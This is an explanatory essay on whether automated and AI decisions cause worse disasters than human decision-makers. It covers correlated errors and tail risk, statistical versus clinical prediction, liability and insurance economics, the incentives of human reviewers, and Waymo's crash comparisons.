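# Would AI Cause Worse Disasters than Human Decision-Makers, and Would Cost Savings Drive Its Adoption Anyway?

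## How to compare disasters caused by people and by AI

Hospitals, insurers, carmakers, welfare offices and armies now use software to make decisions on which someone's safety or livelihood depends. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and some is artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, meaning a model that has derived its rules from data. An *automated decision* is one that either kind of software makes, or effectively makes because nobody reviews the result carefully.

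Do automated decisions cause more or less harm than people would have caused in their place, both in a typical year and in the worst one? And will organisations adopt the software because it is cheaper, even if the total outcome is worse? These questions need separate evidence, because the first concerns harm to everybody and the second concerns one organisation's finances. An organisation gains from a system whenever the savings exceed the part of the harm it has to pay for. If the harm falls mostly on other people (economists call such a cost an *externality*), a system can do more damage than the staff it replaced and still be worth buying for the organisation. A safer system can also go unbought because it is expensive.

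### Error rate, expected harm and the tail

People usually quote the *error rate*, the share of decisions that are wrong. It has to cover all decisions, not just those that people appealed. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 notices, 1,000 recipients appeal, and 900 of them win. The appeals have a 90% success rate, but the error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%, because nobody checked the other 99,000 notices.

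An AI system's error rate also means little without a *human baseline*, which is the rate and severity of harm when people make the same decisions under the same conditions. For example, rested drivers on dry roads are the wrong baseline for a self-driving car that will also drive at night in the rain.

Even against the right baseline, a lower error rate does not settle which system is safer. Some errors hurt nobody and others kill, and cheap decisions tend to multiply. *Expected harm* takes account of both:

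expected harm = number of decisions × chance that one decision causes harm × average size of that harm

If software cuts the chance of a harmful error per decision from 2% to 1%, but its low price leads an organisation to make 50,000 decisions where its staff used to make 10,000, harmful errors rise from 200 to 500.

Expected harm is still an average, and two very different situations can have the same average. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) objects to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small loss. The paper proposes instead to list every scenario with its probability and damage, sort the list by damage, and add up the probabilities starting from the worst scenario. This produces a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Expected harm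 is the mean of this distribution. *Tail risk* is the chance of the rare outcomes at the far end of the curve, which are much worse than the average, up to and including human extinction.

Kaplan and Garrick also addressed the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added a category for everything the analyst has not thought of and gave it a probability. They noted that the objection applies to every option being compared. Anyone who rejects an automated system because of its unknown failures also has to consider the unknown failures of the human-run alternative.

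### A thousand hospitals

Suppose the staff at each of a thousand hospitals have a 1% chance per year of a failure that kills one patient, and failures at different hospitals are independent. The hospitals then hand the task to one shared system, which has a 0.5% chance per year of failing at all of them at once and killing one patient at each.

| | Independent human failures | One shared system |
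|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 5 |
| Most likely number of deaths in a year | 10 | 0 |
| Worst year in two hundred | about 19 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Chance of 100 or more deaths in a year | less than 1 in 10^60 | 1 in 200 |

The mean halves while the worst year grows about fiftyfold. Nothing about the individual hospital explains this, since each patient is safer under the shared system than before. The difference comes entirely from *correlated errors*, the errors that many copies of one system make together because they share a fault. For N hospitals, each with a chance p of failing and with a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the yearly number of failures is

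N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With independent staff (ρ = 0, p = 1%), the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3 deaths. With the shared system (ρ = 1, p = 0.5%), it is about 71. Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 22 when p = 0.5%.

The example understates the risk from human decision-makers because it treats hospitals as independent. Doctors at different hospitals learn from the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and buy from the same suppliers, so a bad guideline can cause correlated errors. If human failures also had a correlation of 0.1, their spread would be about 32 deaths instead of 3. The comparison therefore depends on how much correlation a shared AI system adds to what already exists among people.

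The shared system's failure rate is also harder to estimate from experience. The human arrangement causes deaths every year, so anyone can estimate its failure rate after a few years. The shared system has a 95% chance of going ten years without a death. But a worse system, with a 2% yearly chance of failing everywhere and so 20 expected deaths a year, twice the human figure, still has an 82% chance of doing the same. After ten years without a death, a hospital director could not tell which of the two systems was in use. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point about testing: checking a sample of decisions can show that a system behaves acceptably on average, but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

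The shared system saves five lives a year on average, so anyone who counts only deaths should prefer it. Regulators have not settled whether a thousand deaths at once should weigh more than a thousand spread over a century. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. HSE later leaned the other way for sites that store dangerous chemicals. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, cited research that questioned giving large accidents any explicit extra weight, and told inspectors to go by expected deaths.

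Two practical reasons favour giving the worst outcome some extra weight in the hospital case. When every hospital fails at once, none can take in another's patients, so the deaths may well exceed one per hospital. The 0.5% is also less certain than the 1%, because it is an estimate for an event that has never happened, whereas the 1% comes from counting past cases.

### Do AI systems fail together?

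On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update disrupted many hospitals at once, though no AI was involved. The security company CrowdStrike sent an update with a programming error to millions of Windows computers simultaneously. Machines that installed it crashed, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of internet-facing systems at 2,232 US hospitals, which were already under way for another purpose, and found disruptions that day at 759 of them, about a third. The number of data interfaces to patient records that stopped responding rose from an average of 6 a day in the preceding two weeks to 128 that day. Of the 1,098 disrupted services identified, 239 were directly related to patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and for monitoring unborn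 babies. The scans detected outages but did not measure harm to patients.

Copies of one AI model carry the same faults. Arnold and Toner list "systems with many instances" among the conditions that make accidents worse, and give the example of a fleet of cars that all use one image-recognition program. Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two language models both got wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions with four options each, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, so, as in the hospital example,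 the models that made fewer errors had more of them in common.

When firms use language models to choose whom to interview, many more applicants can be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

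Forecasting research allows a rough comparison of how strongly errors are correlated among people and among AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now several generations old, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions about world events. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters, using different questions, typically found 0.1 to 0.3. On Spiro's questions, the combined forecast of a human crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models, as one would expect if individual human errors partly cancel out.

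*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) identifies a weakness in these measurements. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy predicts, even if they have no fault in common. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they inferred difficulty from the models' own failures, so this method would mistake a blind spot shared by every model for question difficulty. In a second experiment, a group of OpenAI models looked unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but correlated when they added models from other companies. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell whether question difficulty or shared faults explain the excess agreement.

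When every AI system misses the same tumour, comparing AI with people requires knowing whether human doctors would have missed it too. The software has added to the risk of extreme outcomes if doctors in half the hospitals would have caught the tumour, but not if they would all have missed it. Tests that compare models only with each other cannot distinguish these cases.

These problems may not deter a buyer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately but still lower everyone's welfare, because their failures then coincide.

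### Human judgement against formulas

The case for automated decisions predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that compared two ways of forecasting from the same information. Grove and Meehl later defined both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the data into a decision.

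The earliest study in Meehl's review came from the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age and previous work, and added up the points. He tested the method on the records of 1,000 men. When he predicted that a man would keep to his parole, he was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When he predicted a violation, he was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. Neither psychiatrist beat his method on either kind of prediction, though a clerk could do the scoring in a minute. Meehl found that statistical rules were seldom worse than the experts in the other studies, too, and were often much better.

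Later research confirmed his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially outperformed the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Why should simple sums do so well? Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the way of keeping score almost guarantees it. Take all the people who share the same recorded data x, and let q be the fraction of them who go on to reoffend. A forecaster gives every one of them the same probability p. With a standard penalty, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty for the group is

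q (1 − p)² + (1 − q) p²

This is smallest when p = q. If the future resembles the past, the best possible forecast is the group's past rate, and a formula calculates that rate. A clinician who departs from it on a hunch will do worse on average, unless the hunch is based on information missing from the data.

Expert judgment can sometimes improve on a statistical rule. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Any colleague would revise the forecast, which would stay at 90% if it were based only on past Fridays. Meehl did not deny that experts spot such cases, but he said one should keep a tally of when they claim to and check whether they are right. Recht adds that the result favoring statistical rules holds only for questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and that rules become less accurate as the population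 changes.

So the evidence from Meehl onwards is strong on average accuracy but includes almost nothing about rare, disastrous errors. If a formula wrongly predicts that someone with a broken leg will go to the cinema, that one error barely changes its average accuracy, but a similar exception in a cockpit may be the only case that matters.

### People where one mistake kills

Looking only at tasks of that second kind gives a very different picture of human ability. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives rough estimates. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if drivers make 100 decisions per mile, they make one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. Cosmetic surgery kills about one healthy patient in 300,000, so if each operation has 200 chances for a lethal mistake, surgeons make one in 60 million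 chances. The best image models of the time reached 99.9% accuracy on a simple test of reading handwritten digits, or one error in a thousand. The post argues that builders of AI models had been measuring average performance, while driving and surgery require matching human performance in the worst case.

These estimates depend on denominators that are guesses. In the comments under alyssavance's post, the user ArthurB objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. If drivers make only one critical decision every thousand miles, the estimated error rate rises from one in 10 billion decisions to one in 100,000. Others pointed out that road engineers, vehicle designers and generations of surgeons deserve part of the credit for the low error rates, and that jobs people could not do reliably would not exist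 in their present form.

These objections show that people are not reliable by nature, but they don't refute the comparison. The human baseline includes the roads, checklists and colleagues that help people avoid mistakes, and software has to do better than people with that help. ArthurB also wanted to use a sober, rested driver as the baseline. But if software replaces all drivers, the right baseline is the average driver, drunks included, as another commenter replied. The argument's claims about machines have become dated since 2022, and driverless taxis now have crash records that make such guesswork unnecessary for driving.

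Safeguards designed for people may work badly for machines, though. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders observe that existing safeguards are based on the kinds of mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades. Surgical teams write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue, and people can often tell when they don't know enough. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model may get an easy question wrong as readily as a hard one, and it states errors as confidently as truths. A supervisor who checks only the hard cases, or the hesitant answers, will miss a confident error on an easy question.

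Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of AI's strange behavior is also found in people. Models give different answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls. They also mention a safeguard that no employee would put up with, which is asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This removes the random part of a model's error, but not the faults that are present every time, which all copies of the model share.

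### When a harm counts as caused by AI

Software rarely does harm on its own. People design it, feed it data, approve its purchase and decide where to use it, so an accident involving software can always be blamed on someone. If human involvement ruled out AI as the cause, no disaster would ever count as caused by AI. But the presence of software isn't enough to make AI the cause either, because nearly every modern accident would then count.

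A workable test is to consider what would have happened if people had made the decision instead. An automated system caused a harm if the harm would otherwise have been smaller or not have happened at all. The CrowdStrike outage meets this test on size. A programmer made the error, but if technicians had installed the update by hand, one hospital after another, they would probably have stopped after the first crashes. The mistake had national effects because software distributed it everywhere at once. This counts as a harm from automation but not from AI, because no learned model made the decision.

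Two invented scenarios from Arnold and Toner illustrate the difference between harm caused by using software instead of people and harm that would have happened either way. In the first, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data about a glut of electricity into a public feed. A power company's software reads the feed and shuts down several plants within seconds, before anyone can correct the mistake, causing a regional blackout. Human dispatchers would have reacted slowly enough to receive the correction first, so the blackout counts against the software. In the second, a storm damages the sensors at a chemical plant, the control system keeps reporting that it is safe to open the vents, and chlorine escapes. Operators relying on the same broken sensors might well have left the vents open too. If so, the harm would have happened without the software, and preventing it would require fixing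 the sensors.

The test requires an estimate of what people would have done, which is another reason to establish the human baseline first. Applying it means counting the deaths a system prevented as well as those it caused. The result does not determine blame, so a manager who switched on a system without testing it remains responsible for what followed.

The words "not at that size" matter most where software makes far more decisions than people could. Suppose an office whose clerks can send 5,000 demands for payment a year buys a program that sends 500,000. Even if the clerks would have made the same mistake in every letter, they could have sent only 5,000, so the harm done by the other 495,000 counts against the program.

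## Why cost savings can lead to adoption even when harm rises

An organisation can gain from software that does more harm than its staff did, if enough of that harm falls on other people. The share that must fall on others depends on the saving per decision and the size of the added harm.

### The condition for harmful adoption

Let b be the money an organisation saves per decision by using software instead of staff. Let h be the added expected harm per decision, in dollars, and s the share of that harm which the organisation pays for itself, through compensation, fines, repairs or lost customers. An organisation that looks only at its own finances adopts the software when b > s × h. Everyone together, the organisation included, loses when b < h. Adoption is therefore both profitable and harmful when

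s × h < b < h

Suppose staff cost $15 per decision and software costs $5, a saving of $10. The chance that a decision is wrong and causes $1 million of harm is 1 in 100,000 with staff and 3 in 100,000 with software, so software adds $20 of expected harm per decision. The organisation pays for 30% of any harm.

| Per decision | Staff | Software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $15 | $5 | −$10 |
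| Expected harm | $10 | $30 | +$20 |
| Part of the harm the organisation pays | $3 | $9 | +$6 |
| Cost to the organisation | $18 | $14 | −$4 |
| Cost to everyone together | $25 | $35 | +$10 |

The organisation adopts the software because the software saves it $10 per decision and it bears only $6 of the added harm. It gains $4 per decision, but other people lose $14, for a combined net loss of $10. Over a million decisions a year, the organisation's profit rises by $4 million, while the number of million-dollar harms rises from about 10 to about 30.

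An organisation that had to pay for more than half of the harm would keep its staff, even with the same software and the same saving. So predicting adoption requires knowing who pays when a system fails, as well as its safety record and price.

### More deaths at a lower total cost

In this example "worse" means a higher total cost, but people who ask whether AI does more harm often mean deaths, and software can lower the total cost while causing more deaths. Governments put a price on a statistical death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose that price is $10 million, and that software saves $10 per decision but raises the chance of a death by 1 in 2 million. The added harm is then $5 per decision. Over 10 million decisions, the software saves $100 million and kills five more people on average, a harm priced at $50 million.

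On paper, society as a whole is $50 million better off. An organisation that paid the full cost of every death would still adopt the software, so making adopters pay for deaths prevents adoption only when it raises total cost. The $50 million might save more than five lives if it were spent elsewhere, since a health service that can save a life for $5 million could save ten. But the money belongs to the adopter, who may pay it out to shareholders instead.

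### Cheap decisions multiply

Total harm can rise even when the error rate falls, if the organisation makes enough additional decisions. For example, if harmful errors per decision fall by 40% but the organisation makes three times as many decisions, total harm rises by 80% (0.6 × 3 = 1.8).

An organisation that keeps spending the same amount will triple the number of decisions it makes if the cost of each falls from $15 to $5. A budget of $15 million buys one million decisions at the higher price and three million at the lower. With errors 40% rarer, total harm rises once volume has grown by more than two thirds.

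The extra decisions may also do good. Two million additional medical scans will find some tumours that nobody would have looked for, and the total should include those patients as well as the ones the scans mislead. Other extra decisions, such as two million additional demands for payment, bring in money for the sender but probably don't benefit the recipients.

### Savings arrive before the harm

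A small organisation that makes 1,000 decisions a year with the software in the table saves $10,000 every year. Its yearly chance of causing a million-dollar harm rises from about 1% to about 3%. After ten years it has saved $100,000, and there is a 74% chance that it has caused no such harm, compared with 90% if it had kept its staff. Most managers would therefore see ten years of savings and no million-dollar harm. Only someone who pooled the records of a thousand such organisations would notice that these harms had tripled.

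Delay weakens the deterrent further, because firms treat a future cost as smaller than a present one. If the harm comes to light after ten years and the firm discounts future costs at 10% a year, the $20 cost counts as only $7.71 today. The firm would then adopt the software for a $10 saving even if it expected to pay for all of the harm. At 3%, which is closer to the rates governments use for public projects, the $20 counts as $14.88, so adoption still loses money overall.

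The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example is AI-made sexual imagery of people who did not consent to it, who suffer the psychological and social harm. The report explains why companies would spend too little on safety but does not estimate the shortfall.

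Some of the harm falls on the firm itself. Boeing paid heavily for the two crashes of its 737 MAX, and some companies that replaced staff with AI have since rehired people. The managers in these cases misjudged their own firms' costs, and the losses gave them a reason to change their decisions. Managers do not have that financial reason when the costs fall on outsiders.

Competition adds to the pressure to adopt. In the table, a decision costs $18 with staff and $14 with software. A firm that uses software can charge $16, make a profit and take customers from a careful rival that keeps its staff. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers, who risk losing market share if they delay a release for more testing, and among governments that fear falling behind other countries.

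*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this pressure mathematically for a different kind of harm. In the model, workers who lose their jobs to software spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. A firm that automates keeps all the wage savings but, if there are N equal firms, loses only 1/N of the total lost sales, so more competitors mean more automation. In one illustrative case with very many firms, software costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Firms then automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

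The numbers in that case are assumptions, and the harm is lost demand rather than accidents. This difference matters for policy because a monopolist in the model automates less only because it bears all the lost sales itself. It would not have that reason to hold back if its software injured bystanders.

### Does unsafe technology deter its own users?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued that an unsafe technology can hardly make the world much worse if its failures mainly affect the people who use it. If flying were so dangerous that the risk outweighed the benefit, people would not fly. If they do fly, they are better off on average, even though some of them die. When users bear all the harm, s = 1, so s × h equals h and there is no gap between them in which harmful adoption could occur. Great harm requires failures that affect non-users, as when a virus escapes from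 a laboratory.

Garfinkel also doubted that this kind of externality would last. He argued that the more unsafe a technology is, the less incentive anyone has to develop or use it, and that making it safer is largely an engineering problem that everyone has some reason to solve. He was more worried about technologies that harm outsiders while working as intended.

Max Daniel replied that competition can outweigh the deterrent. During the Cold War, American policymakers knowingly accepted a risk of accidents to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Several crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though none caused a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governs Greenland, wanted less risk but could not develop a safer substitute, and the flights violated the nuclear-free zone it had declared. Daniel also disputed that safety is mainly an engineering problem, because accidents often depend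 on maintenance, checklists and organisational culture.

Daniel acknowledged that the United States eventually replaced the airborne bombers with missiles and submarines. Garfinkel answered that such weapons are unusual because they can be valuable enough to justify very high risks, they are designed to endanger other people, and keeping them ready for use makes accidents harder to prevent. He found it much harder to believe that failures in ordinary, dispersed uses of AI could permanently damage the world.

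Garfinkel's argument works when the buyer of a technology is also the person at risk and knows what the risk is. Many automated decisions do not meet these conditions. An insurer buys claims software, for example, but a patient goes without treatment when it errs. A patient who learns of the error might change insurers, but someone who depends on a state benefit cannot switch to another welfare office. Still, the argument implies a limit on how harmful an adopted system can be. Software that causes harm worth ten times its savings will attract only buyers who pay for less than a tenth of that harm.

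Daniel's reply suggests that part of an adopter's gain may be somebody else's loss, which the simple condition leaves out. If one army gains $10 from faster software and $8 of that comes at the expense of a rival's security, the two armies together gain only $2. Suppose the software also does $6 of harm to the army using it. That army still gains $4, so it adopts the software, while the two armies together lose $4.

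*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a paper on the economics of AI that could do most human work, includes a small model of an AI race between two countries. Each wants to maximise its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows progress. Both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out harm from accidents, so a country would cut safety just as far if it did not care about its rival. The model therefore does not show that countries that feared accidents would race.

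### Liability and the limit of a firm's assets

Courts can raise s by making those who cause harm compensate their victims. A firm that had to compensate every victim in full would weigh the whole $20 against its $10 saving and keep its staff. A firm pays under strict liability even if it was careful, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

In practice, the share is lower because some victims never win damages, and damages may not cover all of a victim's losses. If half the victims find out who harmed them, sue and win, and the damages cover 60% of their losses, s is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as in the table. A court could restore the full deterrent by multiplying damages by about 3.3, but it would have to know how many victims never came forward. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI. Victims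 may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is split among the model's developer, the company that builds an application on the model, the organisation that deploys the application and the person who uses it.

A court also cannot collect more than a firm owns. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to compensate its victims fully, which gives it too little reason to take care. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets buys software that adds a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year, or 5% of the harm. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $10 million a year and the company's expected loss is still $50,000, or 0.5%, so liability deters less relative to the harm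 as the potential disaster grows.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the companies that develop the most advanced AI models would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. It uses damages of about $20 billion as the test because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. A company that could pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay for a larger disaster. Most hospitals and start-ups that use these models would go bankrupt long before the damages they owed reached $20 billion.

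Compulsory insurance can partly solve the problem of companies being unable to pay for harm that exceeds their assets. An insurer that covers claims up to $1 billion would charge the company in the example about $1 million a year for the added risk, plus the insurer's own costs. The company then pays for the full expected harm through its regular premiums, whereas without insurance it could use bankruptcy to avoid paying for a disaster. But the insurer has to be able to tell safe software from unsafe software, because if it charges the same premium for both, the company has no reason to choose the safe one.

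Insurers also depend on their clients' claims being mostly independent. If the clients all use one AI model, a single failure can produce claims from all of them at once, as with the thousand hospitals that share one system. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, the insurer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not they share a model, but if they do, it pays $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

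*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the insurance industry's usual criteria to the failure of a shared model. Such failures are random and clients cannot trigger them for a payout, but all the clients claim at once, and a premium that covered the largest possible loss would be more than they would plausibly pay. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that an insurer does not solve this by signing up more customers of the same AI provider, because a faulty update reaches all of them together. That paper proposes private insurance for ordinary harms and a public or pooled fund for system-wide failures. The fund would compensate victims, but unless it charged the users of risky models, taxpayers would carry the risk and the users' own share of the harm would fall again.

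Catalini and colleagues also suspect that private insurers could not cover the wider damage from near-human-level systems. They want governments to require standard incident reports and records of what each system did, because insurers would otherwise have nothing to base their prices on.

### Why firms leave decisions unchecked

*Human review*, in which a person can check and reverse an automated decision before it takes effect, might prevent much of the added harm. Suppose that in the original example a review costs $7 per decision and reduces the risk to the level of the human staff. The total cost to everyone is then $22 per decision ($5 for the software, $7 for the review and $10 for the remaining harm), compared with $25 for staff and $35 for unchecked software. But the organisation would spend $7 on the review to save only $6 of the harm it pays for, so it will use the software without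 review.

Catalini and colleagues generalise this comparison to the whole economy. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with the wage of a person who could do it, and the cost of verifying the result with the budget available for verification. The cost of verifying is

wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ stock of human experience

When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, firms profit from running software unchecked. This has been called the "runaway risk zone". More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while verification may become more expensive because junior staff who no longer do the routine work don't gain the experience to check it. Firms could use AI to check AI, but both systems may miss the same errors.

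Their explanation of why firms verify too little uses the same idea as the share s. Each firm bears only a fraction of the social cost of a failure, so it spends less on verification when that fraction is smaller. Its spending approaches zero as the fraction does.

The paper does not establish how much of the economy is in this position. The core model takes wages and verification budgets as inputs, and the extension in which liability determines the budget is only a sketch, with the full treatment left to a later version. The paper's measure of hidden harm covers only work done by software, so it cannot show that unchecked software does worse than the people it replaced.

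One of their real cases supports Garfinkel's view as much as their own. Zillow, an American property company, bought houses using a pricing model that systematically overvalued them, and its house-buying business collapsed in 2021. Zillow bore most of the losses itself and stopped buying houses this way.

### The price of a reviewer's attention

Even a firm that wants human review may struggle to get it. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises 2025 research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school. As AI errors become rarer, a reviewer spends more effort on results that were already correct, so an employer has to pay more to keep the reviewer attentive. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says workers put in less effort because they rationally calculate that careful checking will probably find nothing. On this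 account, attention would lapse even without *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The reward needed to get a reviewer to check carefully can rise quickly as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose careful checking takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 per case and catches 90% of the AI's errors. The employer pays a reward R for each case that turns out to be correct. Checking changes the outcome only if the AI was wrong, which happens with probability p, so it raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × 0.9. The reviewer will check only if this is at least $1. R therefore has to be about $111 when the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, and about $11,100 when it is wrong once in 10,000. The employer owes that sum for nearly every case, because nearly every case is correct.

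Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more complicated pay schemes that depend only on the accuracy of the final results, the required pay may grow more slowly, but it still has no upper limit. The proof assumes that the employer cannot observe effort and that pay never falls below zero, so a reviewer who misses an error cannot be fined $11,100 for it.

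The same paper proposes a solution in which the employer plants errors in a small fraction of the AI's outputs and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct them. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a bonus of about $56 makes checking worthwhile, and the average cost is about $1 per case however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or reviewers will check only the suspicious cases.

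A bounty for catching real errors would cost about the same on average. But if the AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would see an error only once every 200 working days. Few people would stay alert that long for one large payment.

Bastani and Cachon's result shows that one common way of paying for human review fails, not that all human review must fail. According to Wharton, a firm facing this problem might rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, delay adoption, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Only the first option fits the idea that savings push firms into unsafe adoption. Even then, an AI that is wrong once in 10,000 cases may do less harm without review than the people it replaced. Bastani and Cachon's calculation also assumes that reviewers know how often the AI errs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*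 (2026) drops that assumption and finds that workers' mistaken beliefs about the AI's ability help determine whether a better AI leads to better results from workers and AI together.

### When competition makes firms safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition. In its economic model, several competing firms rent a language model from one provider. The language model lowers the firms' production costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice. The firm responsible then loses reputation or faces penalties. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for additional safety training.

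Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which helps it take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. For example, suppose five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and doubling the safety data halves the added accident cost. Tsoy's formulas then imply that if the firms do their own safety training, each chooses about 1.5 times the level that would maximise their joint profit.

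The provider, on the other hand, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every client, but it recovers only part of that value because it has to bargain with each client over fees. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they can't arrange this through the bargaining.

This is compatible with the claim that competition encourages unsafe adoption, because the two results concern different harms. Accidents in Tsoy's model cost firms money, so a firm gains an advantage by preventing them, whereas it can gain one by ignoring harm that falls on outsiders. A firm can also invest more in safety than the industry's profit would justify and still invest too little to protect the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers, which an appendix addresses. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that no firm can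 use AI to drive its rivals out of the market. Even within the model, stronger competition sometimes reduces total safety investment, because it lowers the profits that make the investment worthwhile.

Tsoy also considers a legal minimum level of safety. If regulators can enforce it perfectly, such a rule never reduces investment in safety, but a very strict one may cut profits so far that firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. Whether that would be a loss depends on how the firms would otherwise have used the model. In the numerical example, the total cost to everyone of going back to staff is $3 more per decision than with reviewed software, but $10 less than with the unchecked software the organisation would choose for itself.

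## Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the strongest evidence from any automated system that software can be safer than the people it replaces. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the taxis in several American cities. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The software does the driving, but it can request information from a remote employee in unusual situations.

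Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An inflated airbag in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance may have affected the count. But a fleet that averaged nine over that distance would rarely have only three, so the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

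### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The company includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the comparison, because its cars have driven few freeway miles. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor baseline for either city.

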